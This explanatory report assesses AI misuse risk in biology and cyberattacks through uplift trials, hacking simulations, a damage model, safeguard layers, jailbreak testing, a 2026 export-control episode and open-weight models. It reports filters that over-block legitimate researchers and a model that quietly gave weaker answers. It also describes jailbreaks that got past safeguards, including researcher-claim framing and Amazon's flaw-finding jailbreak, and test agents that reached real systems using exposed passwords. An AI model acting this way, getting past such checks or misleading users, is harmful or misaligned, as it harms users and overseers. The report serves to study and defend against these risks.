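Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a test of marginal risk. Beginners without access to a laboratory used either Beam, Reflection's new model, or Kimi K3, an existing one, to plan how to reconstruct a virus. Graders checked the plans for 14 necessary elements. The study was small and its result was not statistically significant, so it cannot rule out that Beam adds to the risk. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

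Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help beginners, according to the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Some later articles describe this precaution as a finding that the models do help beginners, which the tests did not show.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites research in which current models accurately guided a user through recovering a live virus from commercially synthesised DNA. Accurate guidance removes one obstacle, but the user still has to obtain the materials and equipment, do the work by hand and notice when something has gone wrong. An expert assistant might have corrected some of Aum Shinrikyo's mistakes, but it could not have supplied the dangerous organisms that the cult probably never had.

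### Attacks on simulated networks

Hacking involves little physical work, so researchers can test most of an attack by asking a model to carry it out. They build a cyber range, a simulated network of vulnerable computers, and give the model a goal such as taking control of the whole network. These tests usually have no comparison group. They measure how much of an attack a person could delegate, which is close to uplift for someone with no hacking skill.

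AISI's simulation The Last Ones models a small, weakly defended company network. A human expert would need an estimated 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete them all, in three of ten attempts. The next best model completed half the steps on average. The Decoder reported that by the summer, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 could nearly complete the simulation. A full-length test run with slightly older Claude models cost about $85, far less than 20 hours of an expert's time would cost.

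AISI then built harder ranges with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, covers the hardest of them. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while the two newer OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, using routes the designers had not planned. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking for these tests, so an ordinary customer would not get the same help.

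Independent researchers at the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab report similar abilities in *AgentCyberRange* (2026). Leading models exploited real flaws in websites, moved through simulated company networks and altered malicious code to get past defences on the target computer, but they completed only part of the tasks.

Spending more on computing also makes AI models better at cyber attacks. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each tenfold increase in the computing budget improved their performance by a similar amount, and the researchers saw no plateau. A well-funded gang can therefore get more out of the same model than a teenager with little money.

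### Was Mythos a leap?

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months, or less than threefold growth a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI could not tell whether this was a single jump or the start of an even faster trend.

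The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that recent models follow long-term trends, with no sudden jump. It cites a largely accurate forecast of scores on a software engineering benchmark. That is weak evidence about hacking, because a model can get better at breaking into computers faster than usual while its ordinary programming improves at the usual pace.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviews AI hacking ability and distinguishes finding a flaw in software from writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of the flaw. An attacker needs both. Epoch combined about 15 benchmarks, mostly of exploit writing, into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had seen little difference between the two models,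 partly because they relied on an early version of Mythos Preview or on tests where both models scored near the maximum.

It is harder to tell how much AI adds to finding software flaws. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations so they could secure their software. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws publicly recorded was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in free use of its models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for an equally thorough search. In curl, a heavily audited program that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

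Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview was a clear advance in writing exploits, but that its practical advantage in finding flaws was uncertain. That advantage may mainly be fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter. Those improvements would still help an attacker, who could spend less time checking useless leads.

### From simulations to real victims

AISI says its earlier ranges lack active defenders, defensive software and any penalty for setting off alarms. They also begin after the attacker has gained a foothold in the network. A model can therefore pass while triggering fifty alerts, but a real security team might disconnect it after the first. Zero Energy has stronger controls, so it is a better guide to secure networks, though any simulation leaves out choosing a victim, laundering a ransom and the risk of arrest.

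Real networks can also be easier to break into than simulated ones. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta accidentally reached real systems during security tests, mostly through basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. Martin (2026) describes these incidents in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, but adds that, as of September, nobody had observed a rise in attacks comparable to the record number of software patches.

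That changed within two months. In November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). AI had made attackers faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the weaknesses they exploited were not new, and the NCSC thought the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The agency similarly judges in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI will probably increase the speed and scale of attacks without changing what attackers want. So far, the uplift seen in real incidents has mostly been more attacks of a familiar kind, while the simulations suggest that the best models could also support more difficult ones.

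### A model of nine kinds of cyberattack

To estimate the damage AI might cause, someone has to combine a model's abilities with the number and behaviour of attackers. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, attempted this for nine scenarios, which range from phishing by amateurs through ransomware and sabotage of infrastructure to espionage by the most capable states. In each one,

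expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

This extends the earlier simple model, which counted successful attacks without asking how much harm each one did.

The researchers calculated the chance of success by splitting an attack into necessary stages, such as getting into the network and moving between its computers, and multiplying the chances of passing each stage. Small improvements at each stage can add up. If an attack has five stages and the attacker has an 80% chance at each, the whole attack succeeds 33% of the time. If AI raises the chance at every stage to 90%, that rises to 59%.

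The researchers set baseline values from historical data for a world in which AI gave attackers no significant help. They then estimated how each value would change if attackers had a model of a given ability, defined by the hardest tasks it could solve in two hacking benchmarks. No data link benchmark scores to real attacks, so these estimates relied on judgement. Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. This took so much work that the experts covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. For the other eight, the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five imaginary experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. Finally, the researchers drew repeated random samples from the estimates to obtain a range of possible damage for each scenario.

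With the best models of late 2025, expected damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most in amateur phishing. It fell for ransomware attacks on large companies and for espionage by leading states. The explanation in the simulated experts' output was that AI tools might mislead highly skilled attackers or slow them down. Murray and colleagues suspect that a flaw in the method also contributed, because the simulated experts' ranges were often narrower than the baseline's, which removed some very high values and lowered the average. The two decreases are therefore poor evidence that AI makes people safer.

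No single factor accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios. The largest contribution came from different factors in different scenarios, but never from the number of attempts per attacker. A measure that addresses only one factor, such as discouraging new attackers, would therefore miss much of the increase. Because the factors multiply, the researchers compared them by their logarithms. For example, suppose AI raised the number of attackers by 20%, attempts per attacker by 10%, the chance of success by 50% and damage per success by 10%. Total damage would be 2.2 times as high, with the chance of success accounting for about 52% of the change, the number of attackers for 23%, and the other two for 12% each.

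The researchers also found no clear sign that AI lets ransomware attackers move on to larger, better-defended victims. For infrastructure, their estimates suggest that models able to solve every benchmark task would draw more attackers towards large facilities.

### How far to trust the nine-scenario estimates

In the one scenario that both human and simulated experts assessed, the human experts expected much larger increases in damage, in some cases more than ten times as large. The two groups gave similar probabilities, but the simulated experts' figures for quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because these figures are multiplied together, the errors compound. If the estimates for attackers, attempts and damage were all 70% too low, the total would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 3%, of the correct figure. The estimates for the eight scenarios that human experts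 didn't assess may therefore greatly understate the risk.

The human experts are not a reliable standard either. One estimated a value with AI at a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing the baseline. The method also assumes that attackers get past every safeguard and that defenders do not respond with new measures. It handles rare, extremely costly attacks poorly. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

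Their picture of current AI has also quickly become outdated. They based it partly on a model that solved 55% of the tasks in Cybench, one of the two benchmarks. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview solves essentially all of the solvable tasks. The damage estimates were significantly higher for a model that had mastered both benchmarks than for the models of late 2025.

### Do models remove the main bottleneck?

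People who expect large uplift, such as Amodei, think that most would-be attackers lack expertise and that a capable model can supply it. Sceptics reply that instructions were never the hardest part, and that an attacker also needs practical skill, materials, equipment and often an organisation that can keep a secret and carry a project through. The written biology tests and Zero Energy support Amodei's view, while the laboratory trial and the history of Aum support the sceptics.

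AI can add a lot even when it leaves some obstacles in place. Suppose an attack requires both planning and practical work, 10% of would-be attackers can do each, and the two abilities are unrelated. Then only 1% can do both. If AI enables everyone to plan, 10% succeed, a tenfold increase, even though the other 90% still lack the practical skill. But if the people who can plan are the same 10% who can do the practical work, 10% succeed with or without AI, so it adds nothing. How much AI adds therefore depends on how many of the people it helps with one step can complete the others.

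In Hong and colleagues' trial, people in the internet group with better nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at growing cells. The estimated relationship was almost the same in the AI group, though less certain, which suggests that AI did not do much to help weaker participants catch up. This is weak evidence because it comes from one task in one trial, and later models may be easier for beginners to use.

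A larger trial with late-2026 models would be more informative, especially if participants had to set up a workspace, obtain harmless materials and complete the whole project. If the AI group finished several times as often, it would be hard to argue that the need for tacit skill protects the public. The sceptics would have a much stronger case if the two groups still finished at similar rates while scores on written tests kept rising. Automated laboratories could reduce the manual skill a person needs, since AI systems can already plan and run some physical experiments, but the person would still have to get access to the machines and their supplies.

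Models can now do so much of the technical work of hacking that the sceptics' best remaining argument concerns defenders and organisation. Tests against security teams that fight back would show how much protection active defence provides. AISI's experts set up the current tests, so it would also help to have unskilled people direct the models and to compare their results with those of skilled hackers. Outside the laboratory, the most telling sign would be amateurs breaking into organisations that patch promptly and guard their passwords. If attacks multiply but succeed mainly against neglected systems, as the NCSC has seen so far, AI is increasing the number of attacks more than it is helping people carry out difficult ones.

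## What can developers do while they control access to a model?

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can stop a harmful request at several points and can often find out which account sent it. Every safeguard lets some harmful requests through and blocks some innocent ones. Clifford writes in *Preventing AI Misuse*, an overview for policymakers, that no available method is wholly reliable, so developers combine them. Combined safeguards stop many careless people but work less well against skilled ones, and they protect the public only if an attacker cannot get the same help from another model.

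GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey by Isabella Duan and colleagues, describes five current practices. Developers filter the data a model learns from, then train the model to behave safely. While people use the model, developers monitor it and control who has access. They also test models before release to help decide whether to release them and with what safeguards.

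### One request, layer by layer

Developers can remove documents about dangerous biology from a model's training data, months before a customer asks it to help make a virus spread more easily. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could use the same techniques, explains that a model cannot produce information it never learned unless someone supplies it later, through further training or in the conversation. O'Brien, who studied this kind of filtering with researchers at EleutherAI, AISI and Oxford, thinks even simple filtering seems to work, though with limits. But filtering affects every user, so a vaccine researcher loses access to the same information as a poisoner. The customer may also upload a missing paper, or an AI agent may find it online.

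If a model is able to answer a harmful request, its training may still lead it to refuse. It can consider the whole conversation, including any purpose the customer has stated, but it usually can't check who the customer is or whether that purpose is real. Specialised biological models, which work on genetic or protein sequences, can't assess a user's intent or refuse a request, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, so nearly all the protection has to come from controls outside the model.

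Developers can also use classifiers, which are separate, smaller AI systems that check what the customer writes and what the model produces. Checking the output helps when a harmless-looking question would get a harmful answer. On Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, the classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. Distillation means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, and the copy may have no safeguards against misuse. When one of these classifiers flags a request, a weaker model answers instead, and the customer is told.

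Anthropic deliberately sets these classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin. Many jailbreaks only slightly shift the boundary between what is blocked and what is allowed, so if the margin is wide, a minor jailbreak gives access only to material that was probably safe anyway.

A developer can monitor an account across conversations and compare its requests over days or weeks to find a pattern that no single request reveals, as Anthropic did with the dating-app studio. The developer cannot see what the same person asks another company's model.

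The developer can then ban the account. A ban takes effect at once, but the person may open a new account or use someone else's. The French-speaking hacktivist, for instance, used stolen API keys.

A company cannot search a house or arrest anyone, so the most serious cases need the police. Anthropic says it shared intelligence with authorities and other companies "where appropriate", which leaves much to its own judgement. David Stiefel of the Nuclear Threat Initiative is encouraged that Anthropic detected and disrupted the attempts described in its threat report, though readers cannot tell from the report how many others the company missed.

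### How well do the layers hold?

Skilled attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts, according to an update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). If each attempt is independent, this means the safeguards stopped about 93% of attempts. Banning the attacker after three attempts would reduce the chance of success to about 19%. Combining safeguards with bans is therefore much more effective than using safeguards alone, as long as the attacker cannot return under another name.

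Newer safeguards have done better in some tests. Anthropic offered rewards to outsiders who could find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful help rather than a single answer. Nobody found one in over 1,000 hours of testing, though AISI made progress towards one in a short initial test. An outside partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, even when the partner added any of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Anthropic thinks it probably can't prevent every universal jailbreak, so it aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can detect an attack before anyone uses a jailbreak on a large scale.

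*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for each model and subject. Some defences were strong, but testers broke others quickly and cheaply. The same company could also protect one subject well and another badly. An attacker refused by one model can try another, so protection depends heavily on the least protected model that is capable enough for the attack.

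Testing a model before release can reveal weaknesses in time to fix them. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, 527 people without expert knowledge wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and 67 experts assessed the plans. The developer then trained the model against the weaknesses the testing revealed and updated its content filters. On a retest, the model no longer exceeded the risk thresholds. The fixes targeted known weaknesses, so the retest provides much less evidence about undiscovered ones.

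There is less evidence from ordinary use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that policymakers know little about how well safeguards work across real-world uses, and that companies differ widely in how much they disclose. Fable and Mythos-class models barely appear in Anthropic's threat report, which is mildly reassuring, but the public had access to Fable 5 for only about two months of the period the report covers.

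### The Tech Against Terrorism benchmark

In July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism published a pilot benchmark of how readily AI models help terrorists. It graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed. About a third gave real assistance with making a weapon or planning a mass-casualty attack, beyond what an ordinary web search would return.

The testers worded each request in three ways, stating a harmful purpose, giving no particular purpose, or claiming that the user was a researcher. The models complied with 17% of requests when the stated purpose was harm and 42% when it was research, although the technical content was identical. Anyone can claim to be a researcher, though some difference is reasonable because real researchers do ask about dangerous subjects.

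The models refused 57% of requests outright. In another 15% of responses, they warned that the request was dangerous but still supplied the content. They refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about operational security, planning by AI agents and autonomous operations. Requests in the latter group are harder to classify because advice on avoiding surveillance, for example, may also help a journalist or someone hiding from a violent partner.

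The pilot tested only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse that Tech Against Terrorism had identified. It used single text questions with no follow-up, so a persistent user might have got more help. It also did not test whether a company would have noticed and banned that user. Two of the models had been deliberately modified to remove their refusals, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If every model received the same number of questions, those two contributed about seven percentage points to the overall compliance rate.

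Four closed models are too few to show how closed services compare with open-weight models in general. The two safest models in the pilot were Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi. The benchmark provides stronger evidence that safeguards are uneven, and that many depend on what users say about themselves, than of how often a real terrorist would get help.

### Why most alarms are false

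Even an accurate filter flags mostly innocent people when harmful requests are rare. Suppose 100 million people each send one request in a day, and one request in a million is harmful. A filter that catches 99% of those 100 harmful requests will flag 99, but how many innocent people it flags depends on how often it mistakes a harmless request for a harmful one.

| Share of harmless requests flagged by mistake | Harmful people flagged | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people per harmful person |
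|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | about 1,000,000 | about 10,100 |
| 0.1% | 99 | about 100,000 | about 1,010 |
| 0.01% | 99 | about 10,000 | about 101 |
| 0.0001% | 99 | about 100 | about 1 |

A filter that is right 99% of the time about both groups would flag a million innocent people a day. Spending five minutes reviewing each one would take more than 10,000 reviewers working eight-hour days. For even half of the flagged people to be harmful, the filter could make only about one mistake per million harmless requests. The one-in-a-million rate of harmful use is invented for this example.

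Anthropic says Fable 5's safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions. At 4%, a service with 100 million sessions a day would switch four million of them to a weaker model, and nearly all of those would be innocent if harmful use is rare. That may be acceptable when the only consequence is a somewhat worse answer, but it would be absurd to ban all those users or report them to the police.

A company can use stronger measures if it first narrows the group. Suppose it runs a second check with the same accuracy on everyone the first filter flagged. If the two checks make unrelated mistakes, about 10,000 innocent people and 98 harmful ones remain. A third check would leave about 100 innocent people and 97 harmful ones. But the mistakes are likely to be related. A scientist who studies dangerous viruses may trigger every check, because her work resembles what the checks look for.

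### The cost to researchers and defenders

False alarms most affect people whose work resembles an attack. At launch, Fable 5 passed most requests about biology and chemistry, including those for ordinary research, to a weaker model. Anthropic accepted this to release the rest of Fable 5's abilities sooner, and planned to narrow the filters later.

Security workers have a similar problem, because they need to find the flaws in a company's software before an attacker does. Both may ask a model to search the same code, and the request and the answer can be the same. A filter strict enough to block the attacker therefore also blocks the defender, unless the developer knows more about who is asking.

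Developers also need to consider whether users know when a safeguard has affected their work. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 gave users weaker responses to some requests about AI research without telling them, a measure that Anthropic had disclosed only in a 319-page safety document. After researchers objected, the company said it would be more open about the measure. Hiding a safeguard may make it harder for attackers to learn which requests trigger it, but it can lead an honest researcher to trust a bad result.

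### Harmful work in innocent-looking parts

A filter that checks one message at a time may approve every part of a harmful project, because each part is harmless on its own.

Developers can learn a lot from the combination of topics a customer asks about. Suppose a harmful project involves five topics, and 1% of ordinary customers ask about each one in a given month. If these interests were unrelated, only one customer in ten billion would ask about all five. That customer would stand out, even though a million people might have asked about any one topic. But interests are often related, and a graduate student in the right field might ask about all five in a week. Developers can therefore infer a customer's field of work from the combination more easily than a motive.

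To find such combinations, a company has to keep records of what people ask. Anthropic requires 30 days' storage of all traffic on Fable 5 and other models at least as capable, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5* reports that this rule overrides earlier contracts under which some business customers' data was not kept. The rule closes a gap like the one that prevented the company from seeing the chikungunya researchers' content.

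Businesses may put trade secrets, patient records or legal advice into these conversations. Anthropic says it will not use the stored data for training, will log every time an employee looks at it, and will delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, by the consultancy Forrester, notes that governments may now be able to get access to data kept for safety monitoring. A company can only hand over records it has kept, so every extension of monitoring reduces privacy somewhat, even if the developer keeps its promises.

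Thirty days of records are more useful against a fast hacking campaign than against a biological project, which could take years. Longer storage would help with slow projects but would expose more innocent people's conversations to theft, snooping or legal demands.

### Deciding who gets access

Besides filtering requests by their content, developers can restrict who may use a model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* calls access control the most consequential layer of protection, because monitoring, filtering and bans work only while the developer controls how people reach the model.

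A simple identity check makes bans harder to evade and gives the police a name. It does not show what someone intends to do, and most people who plan a first attack could pass it with a valid passport. Trusted access goes further by giving risky capabilities only to people whose identity and work the developer has checked. It also reduces false alarms, because it exempts many of the people most likely to trigger them.

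Developers can exempt selected users from some safeguards while keeping others. Anthropic's Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards removed for selected defenders. The company planned a separate programme for biologists that would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones. Someone who stole an account from one programme would then not get past every safeguard.

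Such programmes favour people with recognised employers. A large bank can prove that it has a security team, while a volunteer who maintains widely used software may find it harder to prove their credentials. The programmes also do little about insiders such as Bruce Ivins, the anthrax-letter suspect, who would probably have passed a check of his credentials and stated purpose.

Developers can also release a model in stages, as OpenAI did in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. According to The Decoder, OpenAI published larger and larger versions and released the full model that November, after the harms it had feared did not appear. GPT-2 was far too weak to be much of a guide to the dangers of current models, but the case shows that early fears can be wrong and that a gradual release gives a company time to check them.

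A developer can also choose not to release a model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic had no plans to release a system known as Model 2, which its staff used heavily. At the time, OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. Withholding a model keeps it from harmful customers, but it does not stop thieves or employees who mean harm from using it.

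### Project Glasswing and Fable 5

Anthropic used several of these methods one after another during 2026. In April, it judged its model Mythos Preview too good at hacking for general release and gave it only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software. This programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let them find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model.

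The head start is useful only if defenders repair the flaws before it ends, and it may be short. Open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones in late 2025, and Amodei has observed that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A flaw that takes two years to fix everywhere would still be present in some systems after the head start ended.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners. In the month before, it had doubled the staff working on the safeguards, which it said were now robust enough for general release. Anthropic was in effect relying on strong filters to replace a short list of approved users, and this approach faced its first serious test within three days.

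### What did the US government order in June?

On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order covered the company's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent the order. Its legal basis was export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners.

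Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, though the government had not ordered it to cut off Americans. The company did this because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers. They had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit a flaw. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive had discussed the issue with US officials. People close to the matter told the newspaper that, days before Fable 5's launch, agencies in the same department had tested and approved the model.

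Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, the jailbreak added almost no risk. Anthropic also argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all new releases, since no company can prevent every jailbreak. The government's full reasoning is not public, so outsiders can assess Anthropic's side much better.

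On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that the department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic's published commitments include giving the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and telling it quickly about significant jailbreaks.

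Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. But it flagged more harmless requests from ordinary customers doing routine programming.

The episode shows how quickly a developer can withdraw a closed model, which helps in an emergency. But withdrawal can also be blunt. Nationality is a poor guide to intent, so the order as written would have left an American criminal with access while cutting off a foreign hospital's security team. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider whether they need controls that establish users' nationality. Such checks would let a company obey a similar order without shutting everyone out, but they would also give developers and governments more power over who may use AI.

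Companies and governments also lacked an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has proposed scoring each one on four points: how much it adds to existing tools, how many harmful tasks it unlocks, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two. A shared scale might have led to a narrower response if someone other than the developer had also done the scoring.

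### The November pause

On 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He explained that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

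This does not necessarily contradict the company's confidence in June. A filter that lets through one dangerous answer in a thousand may be tolerable on a model that gives attackers modest help but unacceptable on one that could guide a beginner through an entire attack. Safeguards therefore have to improve as models do, just to keep the risk constant.

In the same essay, Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that this delay was mainly meant to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. The pause on releases, by contrast, is aimed directly at misuse by customers.

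The pause is also evidence that a company will give up some revenue for safety. But Anthropic decides for itself when its filters are good enough, and harmful people can use another company's model in the meantime. Amodei hopes competitors will adopt similar practices. If they don't, the pause will protect the public only until one of them releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards.

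### Can safeguards stop skilled attackers?

Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether someone can misuse a model depends on its developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them, and that the right choices can make the risks of AI very small. Eric Rescorla (2026), a computer security specialist, argues that preventing misuse by sophisticated users is not practical.

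They disagree less if safeguards are mainly meant to stop beginners. In biology, Amodei fears people who want to kill but lack the skill, and such people are also less likely to know how to disguise a request or which answers to trust. Safeguards that stop nine in ten of them would remove most of the danger that AI has added from that group. The same safeguards do less against skilled attackers, who need less help and can better imitate legitimate work.

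This defence is harder to maintain against hacking than against biological misuse. Hacking can be profitable, so many attackers have a reason to keep looking for jailbreaks, and each attempt takes little effort. In biology, probably far fewer people are trying, but a single failure could be much worse. A developer can reasonably accept that its safeguards will miss some harmful requests about ordinary software flaws, while blocking nearly everything that might help someone cause a pandemic, even if this greatly hinders researchers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) says that biological safeguards also need support from measures elsewhere in society, which would still work after a model had given the wrong person an answer.

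## What can be done when anyone can download the model?

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of the protections that work on a closed model. It can't see what people ask, ban anyone or recall the copies, and other people can train the model to stop refusing requests. The developer can still make the model less dangerous before publishing it, or delay or limit publication. Everyone else can use the time before open-weight models catch up with the best closed ones to prepare. For hacking, catching up takes about four to seven months.

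### What publication changes

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that a developer can ask websites to stop distributing a model, but people who already have copies can keep using and sharing them. A licence can forbid misuse, but it is hard to enforce and harmful people can ignore it.

Removing a model's refusals takes some skill, but only one person or group has to do it. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn that a professional team could republish an altered model for people who could not alter it themselves. They wrote the framework for Concordia AI, which works on AI safety, and Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes its own models.

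The largest open-weight models are still hard to run. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, takes up 1.5 terabytes, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. That is far too big for an ordinary home computer, so most people would have to rent servers or use a company that hosts the model.

Some open-weight models have few safeguards to remove. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or potentially dangerous biology tasks in tests by the safety organisation SaferAI. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. Falcon3's good result in the Tech Against Terrorism benchmark shows that an open-weight model can refuse harmful requests well, but it does not show that the refusals would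 survive if someone modified the model.

### Why publish at all?

A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers and keep its patient records there. A company can adapt the model to a language or trade that large developers neglect. Open-weight models are also cheap. On one set of nine evaluations, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 cost $0.68 per task and scored 60 points, while Claude Opus 5 cost $2.34 and scored 63, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

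Researchers need the weights for some kinds of safety work, such as studying what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. They also need models that stay available, because nobody can repeat an experiment on a closed model once its developer has retired it. Outsiders can check a developer's claims more thoroughly with the weights, although the weights alone do not show what data went into training.

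Open-weight models also make users less dependent on a few suppliers. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June 2026, its customers lost access within hours of a government order. No government or company could have done that to a model running on the customers' own machines. Kapoor and colleagues add that people can decide how an open model should behave, instead of accepting one company's rules. They caution that open models are unlikely to reduce a few firms' control over AI chips and computing.

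Defenders can use these models too. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's test agents broke into its systems. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that a system which stops one attack can go on to stop millions. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos thinks this is overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

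For most models, these benefits probably outweigh the risks. The dispute is about the few open-weight models that are nearly as capable as frontier models at dangerous tasks.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed models in hacking ability. The lag had been 6 to 10 months in AISI's internal tests of models released between January and September 2025. For each open-weight model, AISI looked for the earlier closed model that performed about as well and counted the months between their releases.

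AISI used 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from the level of a technically minded beginner to that of an expert with over ten years' experience. It also used simulated networks, including The Last Ones, the 32-step attack described earlier.

| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
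| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |

The short tasks are better evidence than the simulated networks, because AISI had only a few networks. On one of them, The Last Ones, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not at the frontier even then. A model can get stuck on this network because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan, and the results do not show which.

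The open-weight models were much cheaper to use. At advertised prices, a full-length run on a simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the two Claude Opus models. On short tasks that DeepSeek V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both always solved, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore make many more attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

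AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it did not tune them for the tests. The results cover only hacking, so they don't measure the lag in biology.

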